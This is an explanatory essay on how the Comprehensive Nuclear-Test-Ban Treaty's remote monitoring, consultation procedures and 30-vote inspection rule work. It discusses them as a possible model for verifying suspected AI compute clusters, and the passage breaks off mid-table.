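# Remote detection as a trigger for on-site inspection: the nuclear test-ban treaty and suspected AI clusters

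## How the test ban is monitored and why a signal is not proof

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, whatever their size or purpose. A worldwide network of sensors monitors for explosions, and the treaty gives member states the right to request an on-site inspection, a search by an international team, when remote evidence suggests that someone has broken the ban. The sensors are already running, but the treaty is not yet in force, so no state has yet been able to request an inspection.

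The treaty has also become a possible model for agreements on AI. No international agreement yet limits how far states may develop AI. If governments made one, they would have to check on each other, and they could check AI clusters, which are large groups of linked AI chips, usually in one data center, that can train or run large models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a panel of independent scientists, lists detectability among the main technical arguments for basing verification on computing power. Large-scale AI development needs a lot of physical equipment, which outsiders can monitor more easily than data or algorithms. A large cluster also needs large buildings and much electricity. Some people therefore propose that signs detected remotely, such as unusual power use or unexplained construction, could justify inspecting a suspected cluster,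 much as a seismic signal could justify an inspection under the test ban. Whether that would work depends on how much a remote signal can establish by itself, a problem that the people who monitor the test ban have worked on for three decades.

### What the treaty bans and why it is not in force

Article I of the treaty commits each member "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", according to the text reprinted in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022) by the CTBTO, the Vienna organization in charge of monitoring. Each member must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its control, and may not encourage or take part in anyone else's. The article sets no minimum size. In *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech published by the Arms Control Association, the group's director, Daryl Kimball, says that the five nuclear-armed members of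 the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) all understand the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction. On that reading, a very small test is as illegal as a large one, but much harder to detect.

The treaty takes effect 180 days after 44 specified states have ratified it. These are the states that took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the text, and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's lists of countries with power or research reactors. Any one of them can therefore block the treaty indefinitely, and nine are doing so now. Islands Business' *Tonga ratifies global nuclear test ban treaty in Pacific milestone* lists them as China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan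 have not signed the treaty. The other six have signed but have no current ratification.

Many accounts still give the number as eight, including the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's own page, which leaves Russia out. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000, and President Putin revoked the ratification in November 2023, though Russia remains a signatory. According to the Center, Moscow's stated reason was that the United States had never ratified; the US Senate had voted the treaty down, 51 to 48, in 1999. A later declaration on the treaty's entry into force, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, puts the ratifications at 35 of 44 and expresses regret that one state, which it does not name, withdrew its ratification.

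Almost every state outside this group has joined the treaty. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it on 7 July 2026, and 188 have signed, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026). Tonga's ratification does not bring entry into force any closer, because Tonga is not one of the 44.

Until the nine remaining required states ratify the treaty, the CTBTO exists legally as a Preparatory Commission. It may build the monitoring network, run it provisionally, train inspectors and hold exercises. It cannot send an inspection team to a state suspected of testing, because neither the right to demand an inspection nor the Executive Council that would vote on the demand will exist until the treaty enters into force.

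### What the sensors pick up

The International Monitoring System (IMS) will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when complete. The Commission has certified 307 of these 337 facilities, meaning they meet its technical requirements and count as operational. The figures below come from the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and the station lists in the treaty.

| Network | What it senses | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 |
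| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primary seismic | Waves in the ground; the stations send data without interruption | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic | The same; the stations send data on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Pressure changes from sound waves in the sea | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Sound in the air too low for people to hear | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles in the air and, at 40 stations, radioactive noble gases | 80 | 73 |
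| Radionuclide laboratories | Samples from the radionuclide stations | 16 | 14 |

The seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations record waves, which indicate a release of energy. The radionuclide stations draw in air and test it for the material that a nuclear explosion leaves behind.

Which technology matters most depends on where the explosion happens. A table by the US National Academies rates seismic and radionuclide monitoring as the major contributors for underground explosions, and adds hydroacoustic monitoring for explosions under water. For explosions in the atmosphere, the major contributors are infrasound and radionuclide monitoring. None of these four technologies has a role in the table for near space, where electromagnetic detectors matter most, and the IMS has no such detectors. Satellite photography, also absent from the IMS, is rated "major" for underground sites because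 it can show activity at a site and the effects of an explosion on it. The treaty's term for a state's own remote monitoring, including by satellite, is "national technical means", and states may use the information they get this way if they collect it consistently with international law.

### Locating an event and identifying it

An underground explosion sends waves through the rock. They reach the nearest stations first, and analysts can use the differences in arrival time to calculate where and when the energy was released. At the International Data Centre, the CTBTO's analysis office in Vienna, software first groups signals from different stations that could have come from a single event. Human analysts then check and correct the result. (In 2025 the Commission's working group on verification approved a new machine-learning program, NET-VISA, for the first step.) The resulting bulletin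 lists events, most of them earthquakes, with a time, a place and the uncertainties for each.

Identifying an event is a separate task that relies on signal features listed in an annex to the treaty's protocol. The simplest feature is depth. Nobody can place a bomb tens of kilometers down, so a source at that depth is natural. Analysts also look at the first motion of the ground. An explosion pushes outward on every side, so the ground at every station first moves away from the source, while an earthquake is a slip along a fault that pushes toward some stations and pulls away from others. Analysts also compare surface waves with waves that travel through the Earth's interior, because an earthquake usually produces stronger surface waves than an explosion with equally strong interior waves.

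These comparisons help to tell an explosion from an earthquake, but not a nuclear explosion from a chemical one. Both kinds of explosion release energy at nearly a single point in a very short time, and the rock responds in much the same way. Mine blasts can sometimes be identified because mines normally fire their charges in a rapid sequence, which can leave a regular pattern in the frequencies of the signal. The annex includes this pattern, called "spectral scalloping", among its criteria. But a single large chemical charge fired all at once would not produce it.

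The other wave technologies have the same limitation. An underwater explosion creates a gas bubble that expands and contracts, and the resulting pulses are good evidence of an explosion, but a chemical charge produces them too. Infrasound has many ordinary sources. The CTBTO's *Monitoring Technologies* lists volcanoes, meteors, storms, mining blasts, aircraft and rocket launches among them.

Small events are harder to identify because fewer stations record them and the recordings are weaker. Kimball of the Arms Control Association, a strong supporter of the treaty, concedes that it may be impossible to tell with confidence whether a suspicious low-yield event was a nuclear explosion, a chemical explosion or an earthquake. He cites the US allegation that China carried out a very small test in June 2020, and calls the available seismic data inconclusive.

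The Data Centre's routine screening works by exclusion. The bulletin scores each event on how well it meets the screening criteria, and analysts screen out events that look consistent with natural causes or non-nuclear human activity. The standard tests have not explained the events that remain, so these events warrant closer examination, but they cannot be assumed to be nuclear explosions.

### What xenon adds, and where it misleads

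The other technologies can locate an explosion, but only radionuclide monitoring can confirm that it was nuclear. Nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium or plutonium atoms, produces radioactive substances that chemical explosives do not. After an explosion in the open air, many of these substances drift as particles that filters can catch, but after one deep underground, most of them stay in the rock.

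Xenon is the important exception because it is a noble gas, which hardly reacts with anything, so it can seep through fissures to the surface and travel far on the wind. Nautilus' *5 things that sound move or smell like a nuclear explosion* reports that people often call radioactive xenon the "smoking gun" of a secret underground test. When a station detects some, the CTBTO models the winds backward to see which regions the air could have come from. If those regions include the site of a suspicious seismic event and the timing fits, the two kinds of evidence together are much stronger than either alone.

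But the same article lists the manufacture of medical isotopes among the things that can be mistaken for a nuclear explosion. Some plants make radioactive substances for hospital scans by irradiating uranium. This causes fission, as in a nuclear explosion, and releases radioactive xenon. Reactors release some too. These releases create a background of xenon in the air that changes from place to place and from week to week. The CTBTO describes it as "highly variable" in its annual report. Since 2008, the European Union has funded a project to understand this background better. As part of that project, the Commission had three movable xenon detectors running in Japan in 2025 to measure normal levels there.

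Analysts can partly distinguish an explosion's xenon from the background by comparing xenon isotopes, which decay at different speeds. Half of any quantity of xenon-135 decays in about nine hours, and half of any quantity of xenon-133 in about five days. An explosion makes its xenon in an instant and a power reactor makes it over months, so the proportions differ, and the treaty's screening criteria include such ratios. But the uranium used by an isotope plant may be irradiated for only days, which brings its xenon mixture closer to that of an explosion. And by the time a thin plume reaches a distant station, only one isotope may be left to measure, so analysts can't calculate a ratio.

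Finding no xenon proves little either. The rock may have held the gas in, or the wind may have carried it past the stations. The noble gas network is also less complete than the others. The Commission had certified 26 of the 40 planned systems by the end of 2025. So an analyst may well have a precise location but no evidence that the event was nuclear, or a trace of xenon with several possible origins. An on-site inspection would have to supply the missing evidence.

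### Who decides what a signal means

The treaty does not leave verification to the sensors alone. Article IV sets out four parts:

- the International Monitoring System, with the Data Centre behind it;
- consultation and clarification, in which a state that is worried about an event asks the other state to explain it, directly or through the organization;
- on-site inspections, whose sole purpose is to clarify whether a nuclear explosion has taken place in violation of the treaty and, as far as possible, to gather facts that could help identify who was responsible;
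- confidence-building measures, in which states cooperate so that others do not mistake their chemical explosions for nuclear ones, and help to calibrate the stations.

States should try consultation first whenever possible, but they do not have to. The right to request an inspection does not depend on it.

None of these parts gives the CTBTO's staff the job of deciding whether a state has cheated. The host states own and operate the stations under the authority of the organization's Technical Secretariat, and the Data Centre passes all raw and processed data to all members on equal terms. Under the protocol in the CTBTO's treaty text, "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" remain with the states, and the Data Centre's products do not prejudge them. A state may ask the Data Centre's experts to help it identify the source of an event, but the analysis counts as that state's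 product rather than the organization's, although every other member may see it.

Governments are understandably reluctant to let a technical office in Vienna rule that a nuclear power has broken the ban, since such a ruling would be a major political act. But because nobody issues an authoritative finding, two governments can read the same seismogram differently, and neither has to accept the other's reading.

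The system also depends on states being able to judge the data themselves, and many have had little means of doing so. In 2022 the CTBTO began a program to give every signatory the capacity to use the monitoring data. Since then 17 states have set up or revived a national data center, the office that receives and analyzes the data for a government, and 19 have received equipment. A fair share of members therefore probably had to rely on other people's analysis until recently. Countries with their own satellites and seismic networks are in a much stronger position, especially because a request for an inspection may rest on IMS data, a state's own technical information, or both. Whatever its evidence, a state that wanted an inspection would still need the votes of at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members.

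## From a detected event to a Council vote

Even if the monitoring system records an event that looks very much like a nuclear explosion, the recording has no legal consequence by itself under the treaty. An inspection can begin only if a member state requests one. The Director-General, who heads the CTBTO's Technical Secretariat, cannot make the request, and the Executive Council can act only on a state's request. This rule comes from the negotiations, where governments agreed that they would judge compliance themselves, according to *Commentary on National Implementation Measures for On-site Inspections* (Tabassi, Lampalzer and colleagues, 2013), a guide by the organization's legal staff.

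Other agreements require their staff to report compliance concerns. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) must report violations of nuclear safeguards to their Director General, who passes the report to a board of governments. The secretariat for the chemical weapons ban must tell its council about any doubts it has about compliance. Under the test ban, the Secretariat would have to wait for a government to act even if its own data showed an obvious violation.

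### Asking for an explanation first

A worried state can start by asking the suspected state what happened, and the treaty sets out three formal ways to do so:

- It can put the question directly to the other government, which must answer within 48 hours.
- It can ask the Director-General for any relevant information that the Secretariat holds.
- It can go through the Executive Council. The Council has 24 hours to forward the question, the other state has 48 hours to answer, and the Council has another 24 to pass the answer back, so this route can take four days.

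A state that finds the answer inadequate may ask the Council to seek another, and may then request a Council meeting on the matter.

Chalmers and Wingo (2024) point out in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* that this stage has had much less attention than the sensors or the inspectors. They wrote the study at VERTIC, a London verification research group, for the Open Nuclear Network in Vienna. In 2002, the Preparatory Commission's working group on verification began drafting guidelines and template letters for consultation. It shelved the work a year later and has not gone back to it.

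Under the treaty, states "should, whenever possible, first make every effort" to clear up a concern, but nobody has settled when that is possible or how much effort is enough. Chalmers and Wingo show that the vague wording hides a disagreement. Israel, India and Pakistan, among others, wanted consultation to be compulsory before the Council considered any request. Other governments feared that this would use up the days in which inspectors could still find short-lived evidence. Consultation stayed optional, but an inspection request must either report its results or explain why there was none. A state that skips consultation therefore has to defend that choice to the Council members whose votes it needs.

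The Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as a model for the test-ban negotiators, has an almost identical clause, and states have used it. In 2003 Britain told the other members that private consultations, held without formally invoking the clause, had helped it clear up some of its doubts about other states' declarations. Some governments had corrected their declarations, and some had invited British officials to visit a facility. Formal requests have been less successful. After the 2020 poisoning of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny, 45 states invoked the clause to question Russia. Russia called their suspicions far-fetched, released confidential correspondence and made formal requests of its own.

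Chalmers and Wingo conclude that it is easier to build confidence behind the scenes than to resolve concerns in public. They may be right, but the two sets of cases differ in more than privacy. Britain's early successes were mostly about gaps in paperwork, which a government can correct without much embarrassment. An alleged nuclear test would be much more like the Navalny case, and a state that had carried one out would be very unlikely to admit it just because it was asked in private. Their proposal to use informal contacts before any alarm seems more promising. States with test sites could voluntarily describe them and let others visit, making a later signal from the same place less likely to cause suspicion.

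### What a request must contain

Paragraph 37 of Article IV allows a request to rest only on monitoring data, technical information that a state has lawfully gathered by national technical means, or both. On its face, this rules out a request based only on a defector's story or a newspaper report, since neither is technical information.

Some negotiators wanted to exclude national technical means as well, or at least to have the Council treat requests based on them differently. They lost the argument, but a government with good satellites may still not want to reveal how much they can see, and a government without any may not trust images it cannot check. The requesting state cannot simply ask the Council to trust it, because the treaty requires the request to include all the data on which it is based.

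According to the treaty text published by the CTBTO, a request must contain at least:

- the estimated location of the triggering event, including its depth, with a margin of error;
- the estimated time, also with a margin of error;
- the probable environment, for example underground or under water;
- all the data behind the request;
- a map with the boundaries of the proposed inspection area;
- the name of the state to be inspected, or a note that the area belongs to no state;
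- the details of any observer whom the requesting state wants to send;
- the results of consultation, or the reasons for not consulting.

A request therefore needs an event. Suppose a satellite photographs new tunnels and cables at an old test site. The pictures are technical information and might alarm other governments, but a state could not request an inspection based on them alone, because it would have no explosion whose time and depth it could give. If a seismic station later recorded an event at the same place, the pictures could become an important part of the case for an inspection.

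The location estimate also has to be fairly precise. Inspectors may search only the area where the triggering event occurred, in one continuous block of at most 1,000 square kilometers and at most 50 kilometers across in any direction. A circle with that area has a radius of about 18 kilometers. If the true site is farther than that from the estimated one, the inspectors could spend months searching the wrong ground. The inspected state also does not have to accept a second inspection elsewhere on its territory while the first is under way.

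### From the request to the vote

The requesting state submits its request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time, and the deadlines below run from then. The last three rows assume that the Council uses all the time it is allowed before approving the inspection.

| Latest time after the request | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 2 hours | The Director-General acknowledges the request |
| 6 hours | The Director-General passes it to the inspected state |
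| 24 hours | The Director-General sends it to the Council and all other members |
| 96 hours | The Council votes |
| 6 days | The inspectors arrive in the country |
| 9 days | They begin work in the inspection area, within 72 hours of arriving |
| 29 days | They send a progress report, within 25 days of the approval |
| 64 days | The inspection ends, 60 days after the approval |
| 134 days | The inspection ends, if the Council has granted the maximum extension of 70 days |

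As soon as the request arrives, the Director-General must also ask the inspected state for an explanation, and that state has 72 hours to reply. If the Director-General sends the question at hour 6, along with the request, the reply may come as late as hour 78, leaving Council members 18 hours to study it, get instructions from their capitals and vote. The Council must decide unless the requesting state is satisfied with the explanation and withdraws its request.

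The Secretariat has to start preparing before the Council votes. If the vote comes at hour 96, the inspectors have only 48 hours left to reach the country, and the inspected state is entitled to at least 24 hours' notice of their arrival. The organization also has no permanent corps of inspectors. The CTBTO's *Practice makes perfect* (2019) describes an exercise in which about 50 staff and 19 outside experts rehearsed these first days, including checking which trained inspectors on a list were available. A team can have up to 40 members at a time (more during drilling), none of them from the requesting or the inspected state. If the Council rejects the request, the preparations stop.

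### Counting the votes

The Council approves an inspection only if at least 30 of its 51 members vote for it. Tabassi and colleagues describe this threshold as a compromise between a simple majority and two-thirds. Because the treaty requires a fixed number of yes votes, abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no. Any 22 members can therefore block an inspection by not voting for it, since only 29 others remain to support it.

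The treaty divides the seats among six regions. The table shows one coalition that would succeed and one that would fail.

| Region | Seats | Succeeds | Fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Africa | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| North America and Western Europe | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East | 8 | 5 | 8 |
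| Total yes votes | 51 | 30 | 25 |

Regions would not vote as blocs, since Eastern Europe includes both Russia and Ukraine, and the last region in the table includes China, Japan and both Koreas. But the United States and its allies could not carry a vote by themselves. The failing coalition has every vote from three regions, presumably including those of Russia and China, and is still five short. A requesting state would need a good deal of support from Latin America, Africa, the Middle East or South Asia, where many governments have little capacity to analyze the data themselves.

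A request is harder to approve if both states in the dispute have seats on the Council, because paragraph 51 of Article IV lets them take part in the discussion only "without voting". Approval still takes 30 votes, but only 49 members can vote, so 20 are enough to block. In practice this hurts only the requesting state, because the inspected state would never have voted yes, and a no vote has the same effect as an absence. Suppose that the United States requests an inspection in Russia, that both sit on the Council, and that the successful coalition in the table supports the request. Russia is the one Eastern European member missing from that coalition, so losing its vote changes nothing. But the American vote is one of the 30, and without it the request fails with 29.

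This could easily happen, because the large nuclear powers are likely to have seats most of the time. Each region must fill at least a third of its seats with states chosen on their relevant nuclear capabilities and on criteria such as the number of monitoring stations they host. Rounding up in each region gives a total of at least 20 of the 51 seats. Members can lose their vote if they fall two full years behind on their contributions, which also makes it harder to reach 30 votes.

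Because a request can fail in so many ways, some experts doubt that the Council would ever approve an inspection. Chalmers and Wingo cite the US National Academies, which conceded that members might demand too much evidence for any inspection to take place.

### Rehearsals of the vote

The Council cannot exist until the treaty enters into force, but the CTBTO has staged mock Councils at its training courses in Vienna. In July 2012, participants played the representatives of all 51 members and debated a request for an inspection, according to the CTBTO's *Intensive Policy Course* (2012). Andreas Persbo, then the director of VERTIC, played the Director-General in 2012 and 2013. His account is in *Simulating the Executive Council redux* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

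The 2012 Council settled the matter without a vote by asking the CTBTO to carry out confidence-building measures, and no inspection took place. Persbo thought this solution was smart and stayed within the treaty, but was dangerous because radioactive evidence would decay while the measures went on.

In 2013 the suspect was Azania, a fictional country modeled on South Africa. A seismic event occurred there on 18 May at a weapons range that had once been a nuclear test site, and Azania said it had set off about 2.5 kilotons of chemical explosive. Equilibria, a fictional country modeled on Austria, didn't believe this and requested an inspection. In the scenario's back story, the Council turned this request down because there was no radioactive evidence. Then, in July, two monitoring stations on islands in the Indian Ocean detected radioactive xenon. Azania was also a major producer of medical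 isotopes, so the xenon could have come from that work. Equilibria made a second request on 17 July, which is where the players began.

A straw poll found 25 votes in favor, too few for the request to pass. With 45 minutes left before the deadline, the chair drew India at random to vote first. After a long statement, the player representing India switched to yes. Several others switched too, and the request passed by two votes. Many players said afterward that they had followed India because it was a powerful non-aligned country that they were reluctant to oppose. Persbo thought the result might have been different if the chair had drawn another country.

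Course participants do not answer to a government, so the game is weak evidence of how real members would vote. It does show that a few undecided members can matter a lot when a request is near the threshold, since players had the same evidence before and after India spoke. Some players complained that the game was unrealistic because they had no technical advisers. Persbo replied on Arms Control Wonk that some real members would also have to vote without the technical knowledge. He expected a real dispute would most likely be between nuclear powers, with presidents telephoning other governments to call in favors.

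The players also found a gap in the rules on information. Some wanted to see the IAEA's records on Azania's nuclear material, because a country under safeguards would have had to hide the material for a bomb. Before a vote, the Director-General passes on monitoring data, anything that member states provide and relevant information from within the Secretariat. Persbo read the treaty as not allowing the Director-General to ask the IAEA for information. A member state could have presented the records itself, but the IAEA was unlikely to give confidential safeguards records to anyone except the state they concerned.

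The CTBTO has repeated the simulation since, but it has published few results. The CTBTO (2013) reports a full-day session on Azania for 25 junior diplomats, and the CTBTO's *CTBT Public Policy Course* (2014) describes a two-day version with all 51 roles. Neither account gives the outcome. The organization's senior managers also rehearsed their own part in the process in June 2022 and December 2023. The CTBTO's *OSI Tabletop Exercise strengthens collaboration to prepare for CTBT’s entry into force* (2024) describes the second exercise, in which Panama's ambassador played the envoy of an inspected state and negotiated with the managers over confidential information.

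### Penalties for abusive requests

A state that makes a request in bad faith risks a penalty. If the Council rejects a request because it is "frivolous or abusive", or ends an inspection for that reason, it must consider measures against the requesting state. It may make that state pay for the preparations, suspend its right to request inspections for a time, or suspend its right to serve on the Council. A state does not face these measures if its request simply fails to win 30 votes.

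In the 2013 simulation, some delegations tried to use this provision before the vote. They moved to have the Council consider at once whether Equilibria's request was abusive, and called for its expulsion from the Council. The player representing Iran told Persbo that if the request failed, its opponents could then punish Equilibria. They probably would not have had enough votes. The treaty sets no special majority for these penalties, so they should fall under the general rule for matters of substance, which requires two-thirds of all members, or 34 votes. If 25 members had supported the request, at most 26 would have been left to vote for a penalty. The provision can still discourage an honest state that isn't sure of its evidence, because being accused of abuse would be unpleasant even without a penalty.

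### What remains when the inspectors arrive

The deadlines are short because some of the evidence disappears. According to Tabassi and colleagues, an expert group listed such evidence during the negotiations: aftershocks, radioactive noble gases, and man-made traces that someone could quickly hide or alter. The loss of the gases is the easiest to calculate. The share of a radioactive substance that remains after time *t* is (1/2)^(*t*/*T*), where *T* is its half-life.

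Inspectors would look mainly for xenon-133 (half-life 5.24 days) and argon-37 (about 35 days). Argon-37 forms underground when neutrons from the explosion strike calcium in the rock. If a state requested an inspection on the day of the event and every later step took the maximum time allowed, inspectors would begin work nine days after the event. By then, about 30% of the xenon-133 and 84% of the argon-37 would remain.

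Nine days is optimistic because the count starts with the request. Before that, analysts need time to locate and study the event, and a government needs time to decide whether to make an accusation. The table assumes nine days from request to fieldwork in every case.

| When the state makes its request | Days from event to fieldwork | Xenon-133 left | Argon-37 left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the day of the event | 9 | 30% | 84% |
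| After four days of consultation through the Council | 13 | 18% | 77% |
| After 30 days | 39 | 0.6% | 46% |
| After 60 days, as in the 2013 simulation | 69 | 0.01% | 26% |

The second row shows why some negotiators did not want consultation to be compulsory. In four days of consultation, about two-fifths of the xenon would decay. After a delay of a month or more, inspectors would have to rely mostly on argon and on physical traces, such as disturbed ground or a collapsed cavity. These percentages account only for decay, and how much gas reaches the surface, and when, also depends on the rock.

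### What the inspected state may keep hidden

Once the Council approves an inspection, the inspected state must let the team in, and refusing would itself violate the treaty. The state must provide transport, lodging and meals, which the organization reimburses, and make every reasonable effort to show that it has complied with the ban. But a suspicious event may well have happened near a military base or a weapons laboratory, and no government would have signed a treaty that gave foreign inspectors unrestricted access to such places. The treaty therefore provides for managed access, which lets the inspected state limit what inspectors see in order to protect secrets unrelated to a nuclear explosion.

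The limits on inspectors can be extensive. The state may cover sensitive equipment. It may restrict radiation measurements so that they show only whether the relevant kinds of radiation are present, and may restrict sample analysis in much the same way. It can keep photographs that show unrelated sensitive sites. Inspectors may make a first survey from the air for up to 12 hours in total, with binoculars and cameras, but they need the state's agreement for any later flight, including one with radiation detectors. They may not inspect buildings until the continuation period, which follows the first progress report. Before then, they may pass through a building only to reach a mine or cavern that has no other entrance.

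The state may also declare restricted-access sites of up to 4 square kilometers each and 50 square kilometers in total. That total is 5% of an inspection area of the maximum size and a larger share of a smaller area, because the treaty does not reduce the allowance. Inspectors may set up instruments along the boundary of a restricted site and look at its open spaces from there. If they can credibly show that they need to go in, the state must admit some of them for specific tasks, on terms that the two sides negotiate.

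This leaves the inspected state in a strong position. The protocol gives it "the right to make the final decision regarding any access", although it must take its other obligations into account. It may not use managed access to hide a violation, and if it refuses access, it must try to satisfy the inspectors by other means. But if it claims that a locked tunnel holds an unrelated military secret, the inspectors cannot make it let them in.

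The inspectors can record the refusal in their report, which must describe how much access and cooperation they received and goes to every member state. The Council then considers whether anyone has violated the treaty and whether the requesting state has abused its rights. In a serious case, the conference of all members can suspend a state's rights under the treaty or recommend collective measures against it, and can bring the matter to the United Nations. Much of the pressure to open the tunnel would therefore come from what other governments might conclude if it stayed closed.

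### Later votes

The inspectors must send their first progress report within 25 days of the Council's approval. If they reach the site as late as the rules allow, they will have had only about 20 days of fieldwork by then. The inspection needed 30 votes in favor to begin, but after this report it continues unless a majority of all Council members, which is 26, votes within 72 hours to stop it.

| Question for the Council | If the Council does not act | Votes needed to change that |
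| --- | --- | --- |
| Should the inspection begin? | It does not begin | 30 |
| Should it stop after the progress report? | It continues | 26 |
| May the inspectors drill? | They may not | 26 |
| May they have up to 70 more days? | The inspection ends on day 60 | 26 |
| Should it go on after the inspectors recommend ending it? | It ends | 34 |

Abstaining from the first vote helps to block the inspection, but abstaining from this one helps to keep it going. Suppose that exactly 30 members voted to begin. Even if the other 21 all voted together, they would need at least five of the original supporters to stop the inspection. If both states in the dispute were Council members, neither could vote, so there would be only 19 opponents and they would need at least seven.

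The inspectors may also use stronger methods in the continuation period. In the first weeks they are limited to looking and photographing, measuring radiation, taking samples and listening for aftershocks. Afterward they can send seismic waves into the ground to search for cavities and broken rock, and use radar and magnetic, gravity and electrical measurements to look for buried objects. Drilling can bring up radioactive samples from the site of the explosion itself, which would be very strong evidence. But drilling needs a separate vote, in which 26 members must again vote in favor.

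## Why thirty votes

Governments argued about how many inspections to allow before they argued about how many votes an inspection should need. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The number mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The two sides never agreed on a number, and they also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspections.

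Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach the designers of AI agreements, that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could live with, and that neither came from a seismologist. More inspections would have given Washington more assurance but also more chances to spy. Daley draws here on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think a main reason arms control is rare is that the access needed to check a state's compliance can also reveal its weak points to a rival.

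Under a quota, the accuser needs nobody's permission to inspect, but it has no inspections left after the third of the year. A vote sets no limit on the number of inspections, but the accuser has to persuade other governments each time. If the threshold is very high, a violator's friends can protect it by withholding a few votes. If it is very low, a state with many allies can repeatedly send inspectors to a rival's military sites on weak evidence. No threshold removes both risks, and governments that expect to accuse others will prefer a lower one than governments that expect to be accused.

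### Green light or red light

When negotiations on the CTBT began in Geneva in 1994, delegates had two basic procedures for inspections to choose from. A "green light" procedure, or approval rule, requires a vote for an inspection to go ahead, while a "red light" procedure, or blocking rule, lets it go ahead unless a vote stops it. Johnson (2009), a researcher who reported on the talks as they happened, writes in the history *Unfinished Business* that the names confused some observers because the red light was the easier rule for the accuser.

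The United States wanted inspectors to arrive quickly after a simple decision. France and Britain also wanted quick access, but were more willing to compromise on the vote. Russia thought inspections should be rare, and proposed a single decision by two-thirds of the Executive Council within seven days. India and Pakistan wanted approval by two-thirds or three-quarters.

China wanted two separate two-thirds votes, one for a short first inspection and one for a longer second inspection. Before the first inspection, it wanted up to three days of compulsory consultation and up to three weeks for consideration and preparation. These steps could take 24 days, by which time only about 4% of an explosion's xenon-133 would be left. China's own experts had argued in the same negotiations that this gas would disappear after two weeks.

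Israel usually followed the United States in these talks, but its position on inspections was much closer to China's. It wanted a two-thirds vote, ten days of compulsory consultation and a rule giving the Technical Secretariat, rather than individual states, the main right to request an inspection. Johnson explains that Israel feared its neighbors would keep demanding inspections of its nuclear facility at Dimona. Its position therefore had more to do with its chances of being inspected than with its alliances.

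Delegates spent most of the first two years on technical questions, such as what traces a test leaves. By the end of 1995 they had largely agreed on the monitoring network, but the Acronym Institute, a British group that followed the talks, reported little progress on the "hard political choices" about inspections.

### The dispute over national intelligence

Governments also disagreed about what evidence an accuser could use. The United States wanted to allow any kind of data, including data from its own satellites and other national technical means. It often cited Iraq, whose advanced nuclear program had come to light only in 1991, as proof that international monitoring was not enough by itself. China and Pakistan wanted to exclude all national evidence, and both said that they had been victims of false American intelligence. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, accused unnamed countries of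 "a self-assumed mandate as a 'world police'". Many non-aligned states objected that only a few rich countries had these technical means. Russia would accept data from national stations like those in the international network, but not intercepted communications or reports from spies.

Several governments tried to solve this problem through the voting rule. France suggested giving national data a different weight from the shared network's data. Australia's draft treaty of February 1996 set one voting procedure for requests based on the shared network and another for requests based only on national means. Iran's draft, published the same month, required every request to be based on the shared network's data but allowed other information as a supplement. In return, the first phase of an inspection would begin unless three-quarters of the Council voted to stop it.

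Iran had been one of the firmest opponents of national evidence, yet it was willing to make inspections very easy to start if the evidence came from sensors that everyone shared. This trade seems reasonable, since members who trust the data have less need of a vote to filter out bad requests. But under the final treaty, a request needs 30 votes whether it rests on data from the shared network or on one government's satellite pictures.

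The American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, rejected every compromise on evidence, saying that the Senate and the intelligence agencies would not accept a treaty that limited such evidence. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the negotiations, largely gave him what he wanted. Ramaker's text of 28 June 1996 allowed national evidence if it was gathered in line with generally recognized principles of international law, a condition that delegates understood to exclude espionage.

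States with reservations also got a reference to "respect for the sovereignty of States" elsewhere in the treaty, but they may not have gained much from it. In *Article IV*, an article-by-article analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States holds that this principle was already part of international law and that mentioning it adds no constraint. With so few limits on the evidence, the vote became the main protection for a state that feared a false accusation.

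### How 26 and 34 became 30

In a draft of 28 May 1996, Ramaker proposed approval by a simple majority of the Council, or 26 of 51 votes. The American delegation, which he had consulted beforehand, said it could "live with it", but Sha said China could not. The draft required a simple majority for matters of procedure and two-thirds, or 34 votes, for matters of substance. Sha argued that sending inspectors into a country was plainly a matter of substance.

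Britain, France and Russia tried to bring the two sides together by telling Washington they would accept three-fifths. The United States refused at first, and Ramaker kept the simple majority in his June text. Sha then said China would be unable to sign the treaty and insisted on talks with the United States alone, in which he came down from two-thirds to three-fifths. Ledogar acknowledged China's fear that the United States and its allies would outnumber it on the Council, though he did not say the fear was justified. India was already rejecting the treaty, and Washington did not want to lose China as well, so it agreed to "at least 30 affirmative votes", the only substantive change to the June text.

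Thirty votes is slightly less than three-fifths of the 51-member Council, though Tabassi and colleagues describe it as three-fifths. Three-fifths of 51 is 30.6, so a strict three-fifths rule would require 31. Thirty is halfway between the 26 votes in Ramaker's draft and the 34 that China had wanted.

The table shows what the main proposals would have meant on a Council of 51.

| Rule | Main supporters | The accuser needs | The accused state needs |
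| --- | --- | --- | --- |
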